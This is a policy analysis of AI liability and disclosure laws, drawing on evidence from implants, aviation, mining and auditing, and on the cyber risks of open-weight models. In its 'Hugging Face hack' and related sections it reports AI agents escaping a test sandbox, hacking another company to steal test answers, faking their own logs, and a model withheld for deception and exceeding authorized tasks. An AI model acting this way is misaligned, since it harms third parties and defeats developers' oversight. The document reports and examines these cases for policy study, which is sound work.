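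Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that the results would not simply reflect the products that had failed. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. The decline grew as more suppliers withdrew, and it was steeper for American firms than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. They estimated that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. This estimate does not subtract the benefit of fewer failed implants.

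Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. Suppose a developer earns $2 million a year from startups that use its model to design laboratory equipment. The startups are too small to pay large damages, so victims would sue the developer instead. The developer expects these lawsuits to cost $3 million a year, so it cuts the startups off, even though their products would have been worth $50 million to customers. The developer's own research hardly changes. DuPont's research hardly changed either, and Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in suppliers' patents for the materials themselves. A count of new frontier models could therefore miss most of the harm, which would fall on the businesses that build on them.

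Frontier AI developers differ from the chemical companies in two important ways. The companies earned only a tiny part of their revenue from implants, so they lost little by leaving that market, whereas a frontier developer that refused every risky customer would have little business left. A developer also decides how its model behaves and can often watch how customers use it, while DuPont did not design the jaw implant.

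In 1998, Congress responded by protecting material suppliers from these lawsuits if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Patients could still sue the company that made it. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo treat this as an illustration and not a precise estimate. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer when a startup built a sound model into a badly designed product, but not when the developer's own safeguards failed. The precedent therefore supports a much narrower protection than SB 3444 offered.

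### Small aircraft after 1994

Supporters of limits on liability also cite the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Before the act, companies such as Cessna, which had been making aircraft since the 1920s, could be sued over nearly any of them still flying. According to *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005), the industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992. Cessna stopped making piston aircraft in 1986 and said lawsuits were the only reason.

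Manufacturers spent much of the money on claims they won. Beech, another aircraft manufacturer, studied 203 crashes over four years and found that federal investigators had attributed none of them to a design or manufacturing defect. It still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

Production partly recovered after the act. Manufacturers shipped 928 aircraft in 1994 and 2,816 in 2000, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), though the 2000 figure was still less than a sixth of the 18,000 shipped in 1978. Cessna also reopened its piston line. The experts GAO consulted called the act the most important cause of the recovery, but they also credited a strong economy and new schemes for sharing ownership of business aircraft. Without a comparable industry that kept its old liability rules, nobody can say how much of the recovery each cause explains. Although people in the industry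 had estimated before the act that liability added $70,000 to $100,000 to the price of a new aircraft, the average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25 percent after inflation between 1994 and 1999.

Higher production also does not show that innovation increased. Rodriguez lists fuel injection, better seats and better warning systems among Cessna's improvements, which are useful but modest. According to the aviation journalist Warwick, the manufacturers' association claimed that research investment had risen 150 percent in five years. But the association had lobbied for the law, and the figure does not separate piston aircraft from business jets.

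The most careful study of the act, Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), measured its effect on accidents rather than on innovation. The study compared aircraft on either side of the 18-year limit. A manufacturer cannot redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so any change at that age had to come from owners and pilots. Once they could no longer sue, they flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The final version estimated that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). But careless pilots risk their own lives, while someone who misuses an AI model usually endangers other people, so making it harder to sue the developer would not make that person more careful.

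The aircraft law is most relevant to open models, because their developers also face claims that could arrive decades after release. A time limit would make the risk easier to insure. But the reasoning behind the 18-year limit applies less well to models. An aircraft that has flown safely for 18 years probably has no serious design defect, whereas an open model that was harmless for years can become dangerous when someone connects it to better tools.

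### What the alternatives cost

An alternative to liability can save developers more than it saves society. If a legal immunity saves a developer $1 billion in damages for harm that its carelessness caused, the victims lose $1 billion in compensation. Society gains only what the parties would have spent on lawyers, plus the value of any useful products that fear of lawsuits would have prevented. Paperwork and delay, by contrast, use up resources whether or not anyone is hurt.

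In its 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a typical high-risk AI system, costing about €170,000, would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together that is roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. These figures are for products such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, so the estimate is little help in judging what a frontier developer pays.

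Comparable figures for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal bills are hard to find, and both sides have mostly argued without them. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, says that compulsory audits would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety" and points out that the EU's code of practice sometimes accepts internal assessments instead. An internal assessment is cheaper, but it would lack the independence that makes an audit worth paying for.

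Suppose, for the sake of a number, that a developer needs ten full-time staff at $300,000 each and a $2 million audit, for a total of $5 million a year. Most of this cost does not grow with the company, so it weighs very differently on small and large developers:

| Yearly revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | Only the shorter transparency report and incident reports |
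| $500 million | 1% | Most duties begin just above this level |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | All duties |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | All duties |

California's revenue threshold therefore spares the companies least able to afford the full cost. The company in the top row would pay for a few short documents, not the whole $5 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a safety framework and a yearly audit from companies that have at least $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI. A $5 million cost looks severe against $50 million in revenue, but it is at most half a percent of these companies' AI spending.

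Revenue is a misleading measure for a company that relies on investors' money. At the chip prices in the earlier fine-tuning example, training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Spending $5 million on compliance would add less than 4 percent to that cost, which is unlikely to decide whether anyone enters the market. If computing became ten times cheaper, $5 million would be more than a third of the training cost, which is another reason to adjust computing thresholds over time.

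Lawsuits also have fixed costs. A startup would spend $5.3 million defending ten cases at Beech's average cost, even if it won them all, which is more than a year of compliance would cost in this example. The critics are therefore right that disclosure can be cheaper than liability for a small developer. But the developer saves money only if disclosure replaces liability, and none of the three state laws makes that replacement.

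Requiring approval before release could cost far more than requiring disclosure because it delays the release. If a new model would add $5 billion a year to a large developer's revenue, each day of waiting would cost about $14 million in revenue, nearly three times the yearly compliance bill, and a 60-day wait would cost more than $800 million. The loss to the public would be smaller, since some of those sales would only be postponed and a rival might make others. Even so, a cheap test that finishes late can cost more overall than an expensive one that finishes on time. Industry groups that focus on the cost of audits may therefore be worrying about the smaller expense.

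### Counting the patchwork

Opponents of state regulation often cite the number of AI bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws the year before. A company would have good reason to object if it had to obey 144 different laws on how to train a frontier model.

Of the 1,102 state AI bills MultiState had counted by October 2025, only a dozen, or about 1 percent, were AI safety bills, and these came from nine states. Another 320 concerned deepfakes, and 33 were broad consumer protection bills. Many of the rest would not have restricted AI companies at all. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* lists funding and economic development among the main subjects of state AI legislation, so a total like this one includes bills meant to help the industry.

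Only three frontier safety laws had passed by the autumn of 2026, and they do not conflict, since no state requires what another forbids. A developer can satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty, though it would have to send several copies of each report. CCIA warns of "a medley of compliance burdens", while the GW Regulatory Studies Center calls the three laws complementary. The second description is closer for now because the extra work is mostly duplication.

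The worry about future laws is more reasonable. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that legislators in six states introduced bills on catastrophic risk for the 2026 session. A Massachusetts bill copied California's text, but most of the others added their own provisions. Each separate audit that such laws required could add another $2 million to the annual cost in the example. Federal pressure may limit such laws. The GW center credits the president's December 2025 executive order with helping to narrow or roll back AI legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, though it did not stop the frontier laws.

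The patchwork of state laws is already much larger for chatbots. Engine, a group that represents startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and at least a dozen became law. Because these laws can affect startups that have never trained a frontier model, a Congress mainly concerned about startups' compliance costs would begin with them. But the July FRONTIER Act would leave most chatbot laws in place, so it would do little about the area where state rules are multiplying fastest.

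### SB 53's first year

No one yet knows whether SB 53 has delayed any model, reduced investment or driven a company out of California. Developers kept releasing frontier models after the law took effect in January 2026, but it may still have caused small delays or led an investor to fund something else.

A convincing study would be difficult. The law covers a handful of large developers, and nearly all of them come under it at once, so there is no group to compare them with. A researcher might compare companies just above and just below $500 million in revenue, but there may be only one or two of each. Any dip in releases around June might also reflect the federal government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI rather than California's law.

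Relocation would be a poor measure of SB 53's cost. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power used to train its models, not by where it is headquartered, so a company that moved to Texas but kept serving Californians would probably gain nothing.

Developers' behavior is weak evidence that they can bear the cost. OpenAI endorsed a stricter law in Illinois and asked Congress to build on all three state laws. It probably would not have done so if compliance were crippling. A large company might also welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more, but SB 53's revenue threshold makes that explanation less likely.

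### What open models are worth

If liability made developers keep their models closed, the public would lose value that sales figures barely record. Research on open-source software gives some idea of the scale. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source programs once would cost about $4 billion. If every company that used them had to write its own versions, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. People who write free software receive almost none of this value.

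The larger figure does not apply directly to AI. Companies would not actually write the same program thousands of times, because someone would sell them a copy. Open models also go out of date within months, while some open-source programs have been in use for decades.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared open and closed AI models using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Open models averaged about 90 percent of closed models' performance when they were released, and cost 87 percent less to run. Closed models still accounted for about 80 percent of usage. Nagle and Yue estimated that users could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was cheaper and at least as good.

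The estimate counts money that users could have saved by switching to open models but did not. If those savings were as easy to get as the estimate implies, more users would probably have switched. Some may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as better support or security, or doubts about whether test scores predict performance at work. The price difference is more useful as evidence about competition. Any company with the right hardware can offer an open model, so competition pushes its price close to the cost of computing. A closed developer then cannot charge much more for work that the open model does equally well.

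This competition depends on a few companies spending very large sums on models and then giving them away. The implant study is more relevant to these companies than to developers of closed models. DuPont left a market that brought in little revenue, and an open developer may receive nothing from the businesses that use its model. Such a developer is therefore the kind of supplier most likely to withdraw when people harmed by its users start to sue.

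Models already released would remain available, and so would models from foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts. The loss would be in future American releases, and it would grow as the existing models became outdated. A hospital that wanted to keep patient records on its own machines might then choose a newer foreign model, whose developer it could not realistically sue if the model failed.

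## Evidence on whether developers take more care

Alternatives to liability, such as published plans, incident reports and audits, reduce risk only if they lead developers to test more thoroughly, secure their models better or hold back dangerous ones. Outsiders can seldom observe whether developers do these things, so most researchers measure what developers publish, which is easier to count but may have little to do with how much care developers take.

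### Promises to the White House

Sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as adversarial testing and the protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

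Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero may only mean that a company keeps its security arrangements secret. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

These results are dated, because the evidence stops at the end of 2024, before any state had a frontier AI law. The company that scored best on disclosure later lost control of the agents that hacked Hugging Face. One case proves little, but this one is a reason not to treat a disclosure score as a measure of care.

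### How safety frameworks change

The best recent evidence is on how developers revise their published safety commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, developers did not make clear what had changed and in which direction for 64 percent of material changes, and they did not mention 30 percent at all. They left 70 percent of weakenings unclear or unmentioned, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

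The 75 percent figure is probably somewhat too high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if it became stricter in one way and looser in another. An AI model also did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed only about a third of the results in detail. But the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

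SB 53 lets a developer loosen its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Zhu objects that a justification explains why a framework changed without listing what changed. Publishing a marked-up copy would solve this with almost no effort. Anthropic already publishes such copies, and in the one that Zhu checked closely, all five material changes were visible. Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left two of them unclear.

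### Compliance with SB 53

Most large developers had published frameworks before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the existence of these frameworks doesn't show that the law worked. Its influence is easier to see in a second document from Anthropic, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, where Anthropic promises to publish changes and justifications within 30 days, in nearly the same words as the law. By July, Anthropic had issued four versions and withdrawn the first three, so readers have to trust its list of what changed.

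xAI did much less. Zhu found five versions of its framework, which Bullock called "barebones", and no published explanation of any of the four revisions, though a revision made before 2026 would not have needed one.

Few outsiders have checked whether developers follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to scarce public information and the lack of standard audits. In the best-known allegation, a watchdog group claimed in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, and critics said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model working against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Fortune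 (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had put those safeguards in place.

OpenAI argued in February that its framework did not require the safeguards in that case. Because the company wrote the framework, any ambiguity in it gives the company a defense, and no official is responsible for deciding what it means before a model is released.

The public also doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported to California. The state's first anonymous summary is not due until 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law (Mission Local).

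### The Hugging Face hack

The public learned of an attack by OpenAI's models from the victim, five days before it heard from OpenAI. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know whose model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced, and they had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment, then broken into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

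OpenAI's July report says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. But in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI claims it realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be true if the team had noticed something odd without recognizing it as an attack on another company. Either way, OpenAI's monitoring did not stop a hack that lasted about two and a half days.

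SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the hack to the state. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, so KQED goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) say it is arguable that the models used deception. They think the hardest condition to meet is showing a materially higher catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

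The argument that the agents were deceptive has become stronger since the official spoke. About two weeks later, in late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Even so, a regulator should not have to establish that a model was deceptive and dangerous before it can ask what happened.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill's reporting duty applied when a model acted without a user's request, even if no deception was involved. But the incident would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so lawyers could have argued about that instead.

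### Why OpenAI came forward

If SB 53 did not compel the disclosure, fear of exposure may have encouraged it. Hugging Face had hired forensic specialists and contacted law enforcement, so OpenAI could expect someone to identify its models eventually. But fear of exposure can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape the day before, in which a model posted to the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

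Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 cases of losing control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. Some of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial, but the larger number came from an investigation, not from SB 53's reporting system.

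After the hack, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and restricted access to it. The company promised to slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI's technical report lists tighter network controls, more monitoring and a centralized process for responding to incidents. In August, the company paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53.

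These would be real improvements, but outsiders can't yet tell how well they work. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's review to 18 days of activity, though it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The reviewers agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had handled the incident. Representative Greg Casar, who had asked for the agents' logs, complained in a letter published by his office that OpenAI had not released them.

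OpenAI also faced several pressures when it promised to slow development. It was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fifteen states had demanded answers about the hack on August 3, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks after that demand, when OpenAI had already made the promise. The promise could have been a response to legal danger, investors, embarrassment or genuine alarm among the staff.

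### What a violation costs

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, even though the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own safety policies. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

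SB 53's low fines may be one reason to use other laws. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 percent of the $10 billion that The Next Web reported OpenAI took in during the third quarter of 2026.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's unfair-competition law | $2,500 per violation | 2 seconds |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
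| July FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million per violation per day | 13 minutes |
| July FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 2 hours 12 minutes |

A developer deciding whether to break a rule would compare the fine with what it gains by breaking the rule, rather than with its total revenue. In an earlier example, each day's delay to a new model cost a large developer about $14 million in revenue. If the developer could release the model a day early by skipping a promised test, with a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine under SB 53 would be $100,000. The fine itself would deter almost no developers, though the publicity might.

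Even the FRONTIER Act's largest fine might not be enough to make a developer obey an order to withdraw a model. If the model brought in $14 million a day in sales, defying the order would preserve those sales for a fine of $10 million a day. The threat of prison for willful violations would probably deter developers more than the fine.

The unfair-competition law's penalty is $2,500 per violation, so its effect depends on how a court counts violations. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities that California sued, the total would be only $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and at that rate the penalty for misleading a million customers would be $2.5 billion. The state is also asking for binding orders to stop the alleged practices and for any profits from them. This older consumer law could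 therefore be a greater threat to OpenAI than California's frontier AI law.

### The model OpenAI shelved

Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

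OpenAI found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra and held the model back before anyone was hurt, which makes the case a strong example for supporters of testing and safety plans. But no statute required the model to pass a test, and SB 53 could have punished OpenAI for releasing it only if OpenAI's own framework had forbidden the release. The federal government may have had more influence, because it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and could have done the same to OpenAI.

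OpenAI also had commercial reasons, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product. A business that asks an agent to update a spreadsheet does not want it to open the payroll system. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed too, since after July OpenAI could not plausibly have told a jury that another escape was unforeseeable.

Two of OpenAI's release decisions allow a rough comparison. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex despite a dispute over whether the model had the required safeguards, and seven months later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. SB 53 was in force both times, so the law alone can't explain the difference. The hack, the state investigations and the federal interventions all came between the two decisions, but the models' test results may also have differed greatly. Only OpenAI's internal discussions could show which of these mattered. The public also doesn't know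 how many models OpenAI or its rivals released after overruling similar concerns.

### Disclosure in mines and restaurants

Other industries offer better comparisons. Since 2010, American law has required publicly traded mining companies to include their safety records in their financial reports, though those records were already public. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines that the rule did not cover. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. Showing investors the records seems to have mattered more than making them public.

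A well-known finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced food poisoning has held up less well. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent after Los Angeles began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found the same fall in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across the region before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. The changes at OpenAI after July might likewise have happened without SB 53.

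Mines also have inspectors and a shared way of counting injuries, while each developer writes its safety framework in its own terms. Lawmakers could come closer to the mining rule by requiring publicly traded developers to state in their financial reports how many times they lost control of a model. Under that requirement, OpenAI's investors would have seen a count of 80 rather than 27.

### Auditors in Gujarat

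The strongest evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 percent actually did.

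For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the pool, the assignments, the repeat checks or the bonuses mattered most. The regulator could also order polluting plants to close, which gave them a reason to respond to honest reports. The experiment is still good evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own auditors, as Illinois will from 2028. AI tests are harder to repeat than smoke measurements, but a second team could rerun a sample of them on the same version of a model.

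### Immunity for reporting

Aviation regulators protect people who report mistakes so that they are less tempted to stay silent. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports for the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

In 2001, Denmark required aviation staff to report incidents, punished those who didn't, and protected those who did from punishment for the incident itself. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, found that reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This shows that protecting people who report can produce more information, but not how many accidents that information prevented.

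The aviation evidence offers only limited support for giving AI developers legal immunity. Aviation reporting schemes protect people from official penalties for reporting an incident, but passengers can still sue an airline after a crash. A similar AI law could waive the fine for a developer that promptly reported an escape and leave victims' claims intact. The developer could still worry that the report might be used against it in court. Congress has partly solved that problem for aviation by barring crash victims from using the official accident investigators' conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, though victims can still prove the same facts in other ways.

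### Whether liability does better

Ordinary negligence law applied to OpenAI throughout July and, like SB 53, failed to prevent the Hugging Face hack. If the incident counts against disclosure, it also counts against liability. Liability also depends on a victim who wants to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly praised OpenAI's cooperation. Supporters of either law can argue that it might have prevented other escapes, but neither side can prove it.

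Medicine offers the closest thing to a test of legal immunity. Active-duty members of the American armed forces can't sue over careless treatment at military hospitals, but family members treated there can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference and the closure of some military hospitals to estimate the effect of immunity. They found that immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of lawsuits there seems to have led doctors to provide more treatment without making patients safer.

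Zabinski and Black (2022) reached a different conclusion in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, which studied five states that capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Avoidable injuries and complications in those states' hospitals gradually became more common than in states without new caps. The two results may be compatible, because a civilian hospital that expects to pay less in damages may spend less on preventing infections, while superiors in a military hospital can discipline careless staff.

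Most doctors have insurance that pays malpractice damages, and their premiums often depend little on their own record. A frontier developer that pays its own damages would have a stronger reason than doctors do to take more care, at least when it can afford the damages. The medical studies provide no evidence about harms too large for a developer to pay for.

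## Evidence on the safety of open models

Publishing a model's weights gives the same tool to hospitals and to the people who attack them. Whether this makes a catastrophe more likely depends on how much the model helps defenders and on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this comparison into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the test in six steps: specify the threat, assess the existing risk, assess existing defenses, show what the open model adds, ask how hard the addition is to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information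 Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, similarly concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Both judgments were reasonable for the models of 2024, but testers have since measured much more, especially about hacking.

### The test applied to a hospital

Suppose a ransomware gang has competent programmers but no experts in software flaws, and wants to break into a hospital and lock its records.

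Even without open models, the gang could get some help from a closed model if it got past the model's safeguards. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet repaired, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Turning a published patch into a working attack used to require reverse engineers, who are scarce. Anthropic found that closed models have largely removed this obstacle. Its Mythos Preview model built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox patches, and another 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows.

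The hospital can install patches, and a closed developer that notices the gang's requests can close its account.

With an open model, the gang has no account that the developer could close. The Firefox attack mentioned earlier used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into such attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's maintainers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users, so even a hospital that installed every update the day it came out would have been exposed. Closed models can do similar work, so the open model's main advantage for a gang is that it doesn't have to keep evading a developer's monitoring.

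Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first sent its records of the attack to closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its account is specific, and it added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by loosening restrictions for verified investigators.

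Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, since they still have to schedule downtime to repair the flaws a model finds. Companies with large security teams may gain more than they lose from open models.

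These tests show that the marginal risk of a capable open model is no longer negligible, but they do not show how large it is, because none of them counts actual attacks. The July break-in came from closed models, so keeping weights private does not prevent accidents by the developer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models gives defenders time to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before attackers have an open equivalent. Researchers measure this gap by comparing an open model's release date with that of the closed model it matches.

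Epoch AI found that open models released since January 2026 trailed by an average of four months on its general index of ability. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Different tests explain part of the disagreement, and some developers may train on questions from public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar scores. Public scores may therefore understate the gap.

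The most detailed measurement of open models' hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from work for a data analyst to problems for someone with over ten years of security experience. It also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on the network attack it matched one released almost seven months earlier.

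| Who measured it | Ability | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
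| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. But when CAISI tested how well models could turn known flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, against 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview. These results are compatible because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. It was fortunate that GLM-5.2 was weaker at building attacks, since that skill mostly helps attackers, while finding flaws also helps defenders.

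Open models become more dangerous as closed models improve, even if the gap between them stays the same. In June, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in the 32-step network attack. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. They also gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 of 41 exploit-building tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

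Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open model to reach that level. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5, a closed model from June, did so in two of ten. Each success cost about $42. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is better, since Kimi's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, but they do show that a downloadable model can sometimes complete such an attack.

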